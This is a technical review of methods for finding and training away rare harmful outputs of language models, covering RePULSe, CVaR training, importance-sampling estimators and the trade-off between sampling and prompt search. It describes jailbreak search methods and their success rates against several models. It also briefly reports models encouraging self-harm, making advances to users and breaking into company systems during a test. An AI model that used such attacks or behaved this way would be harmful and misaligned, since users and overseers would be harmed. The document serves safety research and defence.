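An estimate is less reliable when a model is trained to lower it than when it is used only for measurement, because training favours any change that makes the number smaller. In the example with 20 features, the estimate assumes that the features are independent. If training made each feature half as common but also made them always appear together, the estimate would fall from 10⁻⁴⁰ to about 10⁻⁴⁶, while the true probability would rise to one in 200.

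In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) also found that training for more accurate forecasts often made the model riskier on many prompts, until they restricted the training to changes that lower a prompt's risk. They could do this because they could measure each prompt's risk directly, which is impossible for failures too rare to observe.

The existing estimators also fall far short of what the argument needs. In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling beat the methods that work without finding failures. Parulekar and Liu have since improved those methods, but only for single tokens in very small language models, and their estimates are accurate only if a fitted distribution resembles the model's real activations. Yang and colleagues use their stand-in for the failure to start training a proposal without any bad outputs, but their estimate stays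 at zero until the proposal produces some bad outputs.

The best evidence that an estimate can beat sampling comes from much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe the distribution of a network's activations by averages, variances and higher-order statistics, and work out how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. The researchers also used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another. But the networks they estimated had random weights, and the inputs were random numbers from a bell curve. Their proofs don't cover trained networks, which have structure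 that random weights lack.

In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) trained a small network on a simple algorithmic task by raising an estimate of its accuracy, calculated from its internal structure. This often worked better than training on the standard loss. The result shows that training on such an estimate can work, but the task involved no rare failures, so it doesn't show that this training removes behaviour nobody has seen.

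The former researcher doubts that the approach can be extended to chatbots. The post's example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a particular death threat. ChatGPT could arrive at that ending in so many ways that a reliable estimate seems infeasible. The centre's usual answer is that an estimate need only be as good as what the model itself "knows" about its chances of misbehaving, but the former researcher could not make that standard precise after a year of working there. Until someone makes it precise, or builds an estimator that works on a trained language model's full responses, developers who want to lower a risk need examples of the failure.

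## Training on bad outputs that were sampled

Sampling bad outputs can supply the examples of failure that training needs. The training program takes prompts from an existing collection, samples bad outputs for them and makes those outputs less likely. Zhao and colleagues presented one such method, RePULSe, at NeurIPS 2025. They developed it because they expect ordinary reinforcement learning to make little progress on failures that have become rare.

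### Why the pressure on bad outputs fades

Reinforcement learning directly discourages a bad output only when the model samples it, and successful training makes such samples rarer. If both points hold, training reduces these failures more slowly as they become rarer.

The first point is true by construction, and there is some evidence for the second. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's probabilities for the first token of its answer became steadily more concentrated during reinforcement learning, and that its outputs grew more alike in meaning and style. The concentration was stronger after training on high-reward examples than on low-reward ones. As probability concentrates on well-rewarded answers, less is left for other outputs, including the bad ones.

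The conclusion is less certain, because a model may also generalise from the bad outputs it did sample. If models did this reliably, the fading of the direct pressure would matter much less.

### A calculation with two outputs

A small calculation, offered here as an illustration and not taken from Zhao and colleagues, shows how quickly the pressure fades without any generalisation. Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, and the good one earns D more reward than the bad one. The model keeps a score for each, z_good and z_bad, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

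p = e^(z_bad) / (e^(z_bad) + e^(z_good))

Here p is the probability of the bad output. Reinforcement learning moves both scores in the direction that raises the average reward. With a learning rate of 1, and averaging over the luck of sampling, one step changes the gap z_bad − z_good by

−2D × p × (1 − p)

The factor p is there because the model samples the bad output only that often. When p is small, the gap is almost equal to log p, so p shrinks at a rate of about 2Dp² per step. After t steps, for large t,

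p ≈ 1/(2Dt)

Halving the probability therefore takes about as many steps as all the training so far.

Now suppose a second sampler always supplies the bad output, and the program pushes down its log-probability with strength α at every step. This push changes the gap by about −2α however small p has become, so

p ≈ p₀ × e^(−2αt)

where p₀ is the starting probability. Each halving now takes the same number of steps as the last.

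RePULSe normally uses the exponential low-reward distribution, which weights each output by e^(−βr), so the push isn't quite constant. The bad output's share of this distribution is

s = p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−βD))

and the push changes the gap by −2α(s − p). While p is well above e^(−βD), s is close to 1 and the push is nearly constant. Once p is far below e^(−βD), s shrinks in proportion to p and the push fades too. Including the ordinary reinforcement learning, the probability then falls as

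p ≈ 1 / (2 × [D + α(e^(βD) − 1)] × t)

This is the same slow 1/t decline as before, but with a better constant. The table gives the approximate number of steps for D = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 10, starting from a probability of 1%.

| Target probability | Reinforcement learning alone | With a constant push | With the exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 23 | 25 |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 46 | 270 |
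| 1 in 100 million | 50 million | 69 | 23,000 |

In this example, the exponential push starts to fade when bad outputs become as rare as about one in 22,000. Doubling β would lower that point to about one in 500 million. The threshold version of the distribution contains only bad outputs, so in theory its push never fades, but it did worse in practice.

The calculation assumes that the program can sample perfectly from the low-reward distribution, which is the hard part. It also treats the two scores as independent, but a real model's outputs share the same weights, so lowering one output's score also changes the scores of others.

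### How RePULSe works

RePULSe trains two models at once: the model that the developers want to improve, p, and a proposal, q, that learns to write its bad outputs. The proposal can start as a copy of the model. For each batch of prompts, the program does the following:

1. The proposal writes several outputs for each prompt.
2. The program gives each output an importance weight, so that the weighted collection approximates the low-reward distribution σ of the current model.
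3. It uses the weighted outputs to train the proposal to match that distribution more closely.
4. The model writes its own outputs for the same prompts, and the reward model scores them.
5. The program updates the model using both sets of outputs.

The last step moves the model's weights in the direction

E_{y∼p}[(r(x, y) − b) × ∇log p(y | x)] − α × E_{y∼σ}[∇log p(y | x)]

where ∇log p(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of output y fastest. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, with b as the average reward of the model's other outputs for that prompt. The second term makes outputs from the low-reward distribution less probable. Setting α to zero gives back ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues usually got the best results with α between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values hurt the average reward too much, and lower ones did little about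 the bad outputs.

The low-reward distribution changes whenever the model does. If training removes one kind of insult, the insults that are still likely make up more of the distribution, and the proposal shifts towards them. In limited tests, a fixed distribution based on the original model worked less well.

The proposal has to cover many kinds of failure, because the second term can only lower the probability of outputs sampled from the proposal. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the proposal to reduce forward KL, which measures coverage. A proposal trained on reverse KL could do well by repeating one kind of failure. Such narrow coverage might be acceptable in a model meant to give good answers, where one good answer is often enough, but here it would leave every other kind of failure unaddressed.

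Even with a loss designed for coverage, the proposal can collapse to a single output. With a simpler version of the loss, if all the proposal's outputs for a prompt happened to be identical, training made that output still more likely. The version used has a second term that cancels the update in this case.

The model could in principle act as its own proposal, with importance weights giving more weight to its worst outputs. Zhao and colleagues show that, averaged over unlimited samples, this is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a much larger penalty on low rewards. In the two-output example, once the bad output's probability is one in a million, the extra penalty for producing it would be over 2,000 times the original reward gap. But training would apply that penalty only once per million outputs on average. The learned proposal leaves the intended update unchanged and samples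 bad outputs often enough for training to apply the penalty.

Small samples can also lead the program to penalize acceptable answers. If one output in 10,000 is bad, a group of five has a 99.95% chance of containing none. The weights in the group still have to add up to one, so most of the weight goes to the worst of the five acceptable answers, and the program makes that answer less likely.

Zhao and colleagues first tried applying reinforcement learning to the proposal's outputs as well, but the model soon learned to write outputs that were bad without being the worst. For example, if the proposal writes two outputs with rewards of −6 and −8, the average is −7, so training makes the first output more probable even though it is also bad. RePULSe avoids this by lowering the probability of all the proposal's outputs according to their weights, without comparing their rewards.

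### Tests on small models

The first experiment was small enough to calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. DistilGPT2, a small early language model, completed a single prompt, "This man is a", with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier provided the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list of mostly swear words.

Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly lowered the probability of a bad output, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended far below the other methods, with almost the same average reward. The fading argument predicts this pattern, and the result shows that generalisation didn't make up for the missing samples in this case. The evaluation is also fairly independent of the reward model, because it used a word list rather than the classifier's score. However, by the end the model was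 writing completions such as "member member", since nothing in this test rewarded sensible English.

Two larger experiments came closer to real training:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | about 1 billion |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Test outputs per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
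| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

Both used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary, and tested the models on prompts held out from training. RePULSe draws two sets of outputs per step, one from each model, so each step takes about twice as much computation. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so the models trained with RePULSe got half as many updates as the others.

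Every method has settings that trade average return (the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model) against the probability of bad outputs. Zhao and colleagues tried a range of settings and compared RePULSe's best trade-offs with those of ordinary reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with extra penalties for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that used the model as its own proposal. On the larger model, RePULSe gave better trade-offs than all of them. On the smaller model, it did so among the settings with the lowest probabilities of bad outputs. Its advantage was greater when every method got the same number of updates.

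These experiments don't isolate the effect of the fading signal, because the drift penalty also limits how far the probabilities fall. In a model with two outputs, a reward gap of D between them and a penalty of strength c, the average return is highest when the odds of the bad output are multiplied by e^(−D/c). For Llama c was 2, so with a reward gap of 10 the odds fall by a factor of about 150, and lowering them further reduces the average return. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore have levelled off partly because it had reached this point.

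The failures were also much more common than one in a million. As an alternative to counting bad outputs, Zhao and colleagues measured the average return of the worst 0.01% of outputs from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from Llama. They chose these percentages so that the rewards would be similar to those of the outputs they counted as bad. Bad outputs were therefore probably about that common, or roughly 5 in each test of the smaller model and 30 in each test of Llama. Tests of this size would not have reliably detected rarer failures.

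The 20-token limit makes the smaller model's results harder to interpret. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the trained model praised the question, said it had no personal experiences and reached the limit at the word "but". The reward model's score therefore could not reflect what would have come next. The trained Llama model, which had a 100-token limit, refused outright.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the trained models resisted adversarial prompts. They ran the gradient-guided search of Zou and colleagues on 10 held-out harmful requests, then sampled 1,000 outputs for each prompt the search found. They counted an attack as successful if any of these outputs scored below the threshold. They report lower attack success rates for RePULSe at a given average return, although on Llama the improvement came at higher values of α.

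With only 10 requests, each success changes the rate by 10 percentage points. Repeating the training several times averages out the variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of requests. If attacks would succeed on half of all such requests, the rate measured on 10 random ones would typically be off by about 16 points. Some of the successes were also weak examples of harm. When the attacked SmolLM model listed vaccines that supposedly alter people's DNA, the first item was tetracycline, an antibiotic. The test suggests that training on sampled outputs can help against searched prompts, but it is too small to show by how much.

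### Does variety in the bad outputs help?

Hajra and colleagues tested the importance of coverage more directly by training on harmful outputs from three different samplers. The samplers were ordinary sampling, diverse beam search, and their own method, which keeps partial answers that differ in meaning. Each produced 64 outputs per request. They then used reinforcement learning with the harmful outputs as negative examples and refusals as positive ones. They tested each trained model by drawing 64 ordinary samples per request.

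| Source of the harmful examples | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| No further training | 75% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| Ordinary sampling | 36% |
| Outputs selected for variety | 24% |

Even ordinary sampling cut the success rate by more than half, so when failures are this common, developers can make a large difference without a specialised sampler. Selecting for variety left a third fewer requests with a harmful answer than ordinary sampling. Hajra and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of failures in the training examples. Diverse beam search's poor result fits this explanation, since its outputs tended to differ only in wording.

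The amount of training data may also have affected the results. In the main experiments, selecting for variety found a harmful answer to far more requests than ordinary sampling did, and diverse beam search found the fewest. Selecting for variety may therefore have provided training examples for more requests, as well as more varied examples for each. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training on equal numbers of harmful outputs from each method for the same requests.

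As with adversarial training, attack success alone can't show whether a safer model is still as useful. Even the best-trained model gave at least one harmful answer to 24% of requests when 64 answers were sampled per request, so the remaining risk per query was not tiny.

### Training on the worst share of outputs

Another way to concentrate on bad outputs is to replace the average reward with the average over the worst share of outputs. Researchers in finance and reinforcement learning call this conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a worst share k, it is

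CVaR_k = E[r | r is among the lowest k of rewards]

Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 95 have a reward of 3, four have a reward of 0 and one has a reward of −5. The overall average is 2.8, the average of the worst 5% is −1, and the worst 1% is the single output at −5. Training on the average of the worst k% therefore puts much more weight on that one output when k is small.

A training program can find the worst share by ranking the outputs, but there is also a formula that avoids this:

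CVaR_k = max_η { η − (1/k) × E[max(η − r, 0)] }

The best value of η is the reward that separates the worst share of outputs from the rest. RePULSe's threshold version uses a fixed cutoff, whereas η adjusts to the outputs' rewards, so there is always a worst share to train on, even if every output is acceptable.

CVaR training doesn't solve the sampling problem, though. In the two-output calculation, it multiplies the ordinary pressure by 1/k once p is below k. With k at 10%, reaching one in a million would take about 50,000 steps instead of 500,000, but the probability would still fall only as 1/t. If p is above k, the worst share consists entirely of bad outputs, so making them slightly rarer doesn't change its average and there is no pressure. A smaller k helps with rarer failures, but training has to sample about 1/k outputs for each one it keeps. Zhao and colleagues regard this waste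 of samples as the main difficulty with CVaR training, although they did not train a CVaR model to compare with RePULSe.

In the closest work from 2026, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues train a single model for a range of values of k, so that a user can adjust the worst share, and so how cautious the model is, without training a new one. A small network turns the chosen k into a mixture of five sets of weight adjustments, and another predicts the threshold η for each prompt. In their main experiments, the method added about 1% to the model's parameters and 8% to its training time.

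They trained Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million parameters, at values of k from 10% to 90%, and tested it at values in between. The table gives results on prompts covering 19 categories of harm. Higher scores mean less harmful outputs.

| Training | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Fixed, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
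| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The model trained on the worst 90% did much worse on the worst 20% of its outputs, which confirms that a model can do well on average and still do badly on its worst outputs. Training on the worst 10% involved no trade-off on this task, since it also gave better results across the worst 80%. On a film-review task, where the model had to write positive text, training on the worst 10% lowered the score across the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

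The worst 10% of outputs is still a very broad category compared with the failures that RePULSe is meant for. If one output in a million is dangerous, dangerous outputs make up only one in 100,000 of the worst 10%. Liu and colleagues show that developers can control the lower part of a reward distribution with little compute, but they don't address how to find failures that the model almost never samples.

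### Mistakes in the reward model

All of this training depends on the reward model scoring answers accurately. If it gives a dangerous answer a high score, RePULSe does nothing extra to make that answer less likely, and the reinforcement learning may even make it more common. Scores that are too low also cause problems, because the proposal learns to write whatever scores low, including harmless text.

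In the two larger experiments, Zhao and colleagues measured bad outputs with the same reward model they had used for training, so some of the measured improvement could come from learning to avoid whatever that reward model scores low. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having a separate language model compare the outputs. On the harm prompts, this judge never rated the untrained model's outputs above the adjustable model's, and it rated outputs from models trained for one specific k above the adjustable model's only slightly more than half the time. A similar check on RePULSe would show how much of its advantage remains when a different model judges the outputs.

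### Side effects of pushing probabilities down

Making one output less probable must make others more probable, and RePULSe's second term doesn't determine which. The reinforcement-learning term and the drift penalty are meant to keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Zhao and colleagues included the drift penalty when measuring average return, so their comparisons account for some of the damage to that behaviour. In their published examples, the trained models still answered questions about blocked drains and drinking water.

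Ordinary prompts are especially difficult because they may have no seriously bad outputs to find. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, the smaller model's proposal described water as an alternative to traditional medicines, a mistake worth discouraging. The Llama proposal drifted into a confused list of metals in urine. But its answer about using a plunger was mostly a normal guide. Making an answer like that less likely does nothing for safety and could make the model's ordinary answers slightly worse.

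Schwarzer and Niekum's training method, which makes a model's worst risks easier to forecast, can also have large side effects. They measured how much it changed the first token of answers to 256 ordinary prompts. In the version that changed the model least, the KL divergence from the original was 0.00004 on real conversations. When they relied only on the rule that training must lower a prompt's risk, the divergence was about 22, or 550,000 times as large. At that level, one model's typical first token is billions of times less probable under the other. Training that is only allowed to reduce risk can therefore still ruin a model, so developers also need to test its ordinary answers.

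### Larger models and harmful proposals

RePULSe's results also depend on how long training continues. With a weaker drift penalty, models keep improving for longer, so giving up half the updates hurts performance more. Here, RePULSe could still beat methods that made the same number of passes through the prompts, but it did much worse than ordinary methods that made twice as many. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to outperform these methods eventually if training continues until models have almost stopped improving, as it did in the two-token experiment. They have not shown this for the larger models, and a developer with a fixed budget may get more from ordinary training.

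The proposal is also a concern because developers have deliberately trained it to produce harmful outputs. If it is a capable model, someone who stole or leaked it could do serious damage. Zhao and colleagues reply that anyone able to train a model could get a similar result by reversing the reward, and that the proposal generally becomes less harmful as the main model improves. The first point applies to people who already have a capable model and the means to train it, but not to a thief who has neither. Developers would have to protect the proposal at least as carefully as the main model, and could delete it once training ends.

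The hardest problem at larger scale is getting the proposal to start finding failures. A well-trained model may fail so rarely that a proposal starting as a copy of it has almost no failures to learn from. If the copy fails once in a million outputs and writes five outputs for each of 20,000 prompts, there is only about a 10% chance that it produces any failures. The exponential distribution can guide the proposal towards failures only if the reward falls gradually as outputs get closer to failure, so it would not help with a model that gives excellent answers except for rare catastrophic ones.

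## Whether one route can replace the other, and how to use both

If a model almost never fails on the prompts a developer has, the developer can search for prompts on which it fails more often and sample outputs from those. Output sampling would then depend on prompt search. But a direct comparison by Hajra and colleagues seems to suggest that a tester who draws enough outputs hardly needs to search for prompts.

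### Sixteen outputs against five prompt searches

Hajra and colleagues tried eight methods of getting Qwen2.5-7B to comply with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. Five methods searched for a more effective prompt. The other three left each request unchanged and sampled 16 outputs.

| Method | Outputs judged | Requests with a harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 1 | 48% |
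| Rewording that shifts the model's attention away from harmful words | 1 | 22% |
| Search over embeddings, translated back into text | 1 | 15% |
| Rewriting by an attacking model | 1 per revision | 29% |
| Rewriting by an attacking model, with a branching search | 1 per revision | 26% |
| Ordinary sampling | 16 | 49% |
| Diverse beam search | 16 | 57% |
| Outputs selected for variety | 16 | 71% |

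None of the prompt searches beat ordinary sampling, and all of them took much longer to run.

The comparison gives sampling an advantage, though, because three of the searches had only one output in which to succeed. It took 16 ordinary outputs to match a single output from the gradient-guided search, and a lead of one request in 100 could easily be due to chance. Success through search is also more useful to an attacker, who can reuse a good prompt but not a lucky sample. The objection is weaker for the two rewriting methods, which got a new output for every revision and still did worse than ordinary sampling.

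Hajra and colleagues tested how much using a single output per prompt mattered. They took the prompts that the three single-output methods had found, set the temperature to 1 and drew more outputs for each. The success rate rose steadily for all three methods. More draws were bound to raise it somewhat, but the test shows that some prompts recorded as failures would have worked on another try, so the scores of 15% to 48% understate what the searches had found. Hajra and colleagues conclude that prompt searches need repeated sampling.

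A more basic objection is that AdvBench supplied the harmful requests. Its compilers had already chosen the subjects, which is a large part of searching for prompts. Someone looking for unexpected failures has no such list. In the WeirdChat catalogue, Chowdhury and colleagues report that a model called Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout, and that DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. A tester could miss both behaviours even after sampling a million outputs for every AdvBench request.

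The rewording tests by Angell and colleagues showed that a request's wording matters even when its subject is right. The comparison on AdvBench therefore supports only the claim that, once someone has chosen the harmful requests and the model fails on them fairly often, drawing more outputs can find a failure with less compute than optimising the prompt.

### A model that needed a different prompt

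Qwen3-32B did not fail often enough for this to work. On AdvBench, sampling 64 ordinary outputs per request produced a harmful answer for only 15% of requests, and sampling 1,024 did so for 56%. Most of the remaining requests probably had query risks below about one in 1,000.

Hajra and colleagues then added the same short text to every prompt. Earlier researchers had found that this text encouraged compliance. With 64 outputs per request, the success rate rose from 15% to 99% for ordinary sampling and from 43% to 100% for outputs selected for variety. A single greedy output for the altered prompt succeeded on 64% of requests, a higher rate than with 1,024 outputs per request for the original prompt.

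The result shows that changing the prompt can achieve what a thousandfold increase in sampling can't. It doesn't show that a search that takes a lot of compute would have been worthwhile, because the alteration was already known and was applied without any search. Sampling still helped after the change, with a gain from 64% to 99%. Hajra and colleagues describe the two steps as shifting the output distribution towards harm and then exploring the shifted distribution.

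### Dividing a budget between searching and sampling

A tester with limited computing has to decide how much of it to spend on improving the prompt and how much on drawing outputs. Let B be the budget, measured in outputs, and let each round of search cost c outputs. If the prompt has query risk Q_k after k rounds, the chance of finding at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − Q_k)^(B − ck)

More searching raises Q_k but leaves fewer outputs for sampling. In the following invented example, 10,000 outputs are available in total, and the query risk starts at one in a million. Each round of searching uses 1,000 outputs and multiplies the risk by ten, up to a ceiling of 0.1.

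| Rounds of search | Query risk afterwards | Outputs then drawn | Expected bad outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 9,000 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 8,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 7,000 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 500 | almost 100% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |

The last row describes a tester who searches for nine rounds and then judges a single output, as three of the methods on AdvBench did. The search finds a very dangerous prompt, but a single output fails to reveal it nine times out of ten. Sampling the 1,000 outputs still in the budget would reveal it almost every time.

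How far to search depends on what the tester wants. Three rounds are enough to find one failure. Someone collecting examples for training would do better with five, which yield about 500. Someone who wants the query risk of the original prompt can't simply count bad outputs for the altered one, because the alteration has changed the probabilities. They can, however, treat the model with the altered prompt x′ as a proposal for the original prompt x and weight each output by

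p(y | x) / p(y | x′)

Xun and colleagues use system prompts this way in PosteriorBench, but the method works badly when the altered prompt produces different kinds of failure than the original does.

The right split also depends on the starting risk, which the tester doesn't know. If that risk were already one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 plain outputs would have a 95% chance of revealing a failure without any search. A cautious tester could draw those first and search only if none of them showed a failure. In the example, the remaining budget would cover three rounds and 4,000 more outputs, which would still succeed 98% of the time. The preliminary check therefore barely lowers the chance of success, and for a model like Qwen2.5-7B it would often make the search unnecessary.

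Experiments on real models also support dividing the compute budget between search and sampling. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) added repeated sampling to existing prompt searches. This raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of compute, and reduced the compute needed to reach a given success rate by up to two orders of magnitude.

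The invented example assumes that every round of search works. This is least likely at the start, when nearly every attempt scores zero.

### Using query risk to guide the search

Transluce addressed this in a June 2025 report on "pathological behaviors" by guiding the search with the lower bound that Schwettmann describes, called the propensity bound (PRBO). The program calculates it by sampling outputs from a proposal model and checking how likely the model under test would have been to write them.

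Xun and colleagues give a version for a yes/no judge. Let s(x) be the share of the proposal's outputs for prompt x that are bad, and let w be an output's importance weight. The score is

L(x) = log s(x) + average of log w over the proposal's bad outputs

With unlimited samples, this equals

L(x) = log Q(x) − KL(q_bad ‖ p_bad)

The last term is the reverse KL, which can't be negative, so L(x) is never higher than the logarithm of the query risk. Raising L(x) means finding a prompt with a higher guaranteed minimum risk.

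If two wordings have query risks of one in 100,000 and one in a million, 1,000 plain outputs from each will probably contain no failures. Suppose a proposal instead writes bad outputs 20% of the time for both wordings, and the proportions among those bad outputs match the model's. Fifty draws per wording then give about ten bad outputs, each with a weight of 0.00005 for the riskier wording and 0.000005 for the other. The score shows the tenfold difference in risk, even though the model under test hasn't produced any bad outputs.

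The original bound also works with a graded judge. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains that the bound's reward combines the judge's score for the proposal's output with a correction for how likely the model under test is to write that output. A prompt can therefore earn more reward either because the proposal's outputs become worse or because the model under test becomes more likely to write them.

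Transluce used the bound to train prompt-writing agents against open models including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, according to a summary for job applicants on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The agents found ordinary-looking prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

A search that uses the bound can miss risky prompts when the proposal fits them badly. In the example with two wordings, a KL divergence of 2.3 on the riskier one would lower its score by a factor of ten and make the two look equal. Real divergences can be much larger. For the question about being "sandbagged" in PosteriorBench, the selected system prompt had a reverse KL of about 25, so for a query risk of about 6 in 100,000, its bound would be at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Such a loose bound can still guide a search if it is about equally loose for every prompt, but that isn't guaranteed. A high score is much more informative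 than a low one, since a correctly calculated lower bound can't exceed the true risk.

With few samples, though, a lucky draw can make the score too high. A later version, which Xun and colleagues attribute to WeirdChat, reduces this error by pulling each prompt's average log weight towards the average across all the prompts being compared. The pull is stronger for prompts with fewer bad outputs, so two or three lucky ones can't easily make a prompt rank first. In PosteriorBench, this version was the best of the tested rules for choosing among system prompts.

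### Searching first and measuring afterwards

To estimate how often a model fails, rather than only set a lower bound, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled new responses to the prompts they had found for WeirdChat, published in July 2026. One of their two search methods used the tested model's internal workings to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated and tested many prompts without such access. They grouped similar successful prompts into patterns and measured a failure rate for each pattern. They needed new responses because the original ones had helped decide which prompts to keep. Someone who tried each prompt once and kept only those that made the model fail would get a failure rate of 100% from the original responses.

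Drawing new samples doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated search often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions, especially for behaviours that were hard to bring about. Their first judge for self-harm counted harmless advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Resampling with that judge could have given a precise rate, but one that included the harmless advice. To correct the judge, they had people review the search results and revised the instructions wherever the judge and the reviewers disagreed, repeating this until the two agreed consistently.

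A measured rate also applies only to the prompts the search kept, and it may depend on which model the search targeted. Anthropic warns of this in frequency estimates from its own automated audits. The scenarios often contained details tailored to the models the researchers had developed them on, so a lower rate on another model might mean only that nobody had found the version that triggers the behaviour in that model.

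Comparing two models on prompts found by searching only one of them can be misleading. For example, two models might each have ten weak prompts out of 100, chosen independently at random, and fail 10% of the time on those and never on the rest. A search on the first model finds its ten weak prompts. Resampling both models on those prompts gives a failure rate of 10% for the first and, on average, 1% for the second, although they fail equally often over the full set. Searching both models and pooling the prompts would remove this bias, provided the search works equally well on each.

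Resampling also doesn't measure how often people send the prompts. Rahn and colleagues search for realistic categories of questions, but even these need a separate estimate of their share of real traffic.

### Sampling simulated users and model outputs together

A user simulator can supply those missing probabilities. If the tester samples prompts from the simulator, samples outputs from the model under test and keeps the pairs with bad outputs, each kind of failure appears as often as the simulated users would encounter it.

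Plain sampling from both is slow, so the tester can bias both steps. Let u be the simulator and v a second prompt-writer that favours risky subjects, while p and q are the model under test and its proposal as before. Each pair gets the weight

[u(x) / v(x)] × [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

A model might fail only when a user asks about one medicine. If one simulated conversation in 1,000 mentions it, and the model then gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 outputs, the overall risk is one in a million. If half the conversations sampled with v mention the medicine and the outputs come from the model under test, one conversation in 2,000 fails. Biasing only the outputs, so that half the answers about the medicine are dangerous, gives the same failure rate. With both changes, one conversation in four fails. Each failure has a weight of 0.002 × 0.002, or four in a million, so the estimated risk is a quarter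 of that, which matches the true risk of one in a million.

The two routes help each other here because the failure, like many agent failures, requires both an unusual question and an unusual answer. Xun and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. To anticipate this, a tester would have to generate both the situation and the sequence of actions.

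Current tools use parts of this scheme. Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool from 2025, generates test scenarios for a behaviour and runs them on the model under test. It reports the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. Anthropic used it to compare 16 frontier models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage over long tasks. But this share is averaged over scenarios written to test for the behaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

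Skapars and Manino built on Bloom with the method described earlier, which rewrites the user's messages and also biases the model's replies. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average rating for the behaviour rose from 51% to 100%, higher than with any other method they tried with the same amount of compute. This shows that the combination is very good at producing examples, but not how likely those conversations are. Estimating that would require weighting the messages as well as the replies.

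The joint approach depends on the simulator. If its simulated users never mention the medicine, the estimated risk is zero, and no weighting will correct it. If they mention it ten times too often, the estimate is ten times too high. Exact prompt probabilities don't help if the prompts are unrealistic. When given RareTrap's meaningless strings in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, the models often generated text saying that they couldn't read the prompt and should stop or ask what the user meant, but then kept writing, sometimes inventing a task or repeating one phrase up to the length limit. This is a real weakness, but its measured frequency applies only to gibberish prompts. A tester can check a simulator against a sample of real conversations, but the rarest subjects are the hardest to check because few of them will appear in the sample.

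Output sampling can also give a prompt search a target. A tester who samples an alarming output from an ordinary prompt could pass it to an investigator agent like those in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, which search for prompts that make a given output likely. This would show whether an output that is one in a million for the original prompt is common for another. The tester would still have to read the prompts the agent found, because a text that is harmful as advice may be harmless when a user has asked for a quotation or a translation.

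### Drawing bad outputs on adversarial prompts for training

Prompts found by search can provide the failures that a new proposal lacks and needs for training. Developers could train the proposal on these prompts first and then on ordinary ones, but researchers have not yet shown that what it learns about the model's failures carries over.

Some methods combine the two routes. RePULSe samples bad outputs for a mixture of adversarial and ordinary prompts, and Adversarial Self-Distillation trains on the model's own harmful answers to successful attacks. Distributional Adversarial Training finds new prompts but takes its harmful responses from a fixed benchmark. Sampling the responses from the model instead keeps training focused on what the model is currently likely to write.

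The model may learn to recognise the attack instead of the harm. If every harmful output in training follows a strange string of characters, the model can do what training requires by refusing whenever such a string appears, and the risk on the plain request, without the string, may not change. Mixing in plain requests should help, although Llama still failed on some of them after Adversarial Self-Distillation.

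An attack may also produce different kinds of bad outputs from those the model produces without it. For example, an attack that presents a request as fiction will mostly produce harmful stories, whereas the model's rare failures on the plain request might be direct instructions. Making the stories less likely may not make the instructions less likely. Developers could weight each output by its probability under the plain request, but this wouldn't help if the attack never produced any direct instructions.

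Developers have to test both routes separately to find out whether training has worked. Hajra and colleagues sampled fixed requests repeatedly, which measures the remaining risk on those requests but not the model's resistance to a new prompt search. A search that judges one output per prompt tests that resistance but can miss harmful outputs that a prompt produces only occasionally. A fuller test would run a new search against the trained model, then sample many outputs for each of the best prompts it finds, the plain requests, and a set of harmless questions that the model ought to answer.
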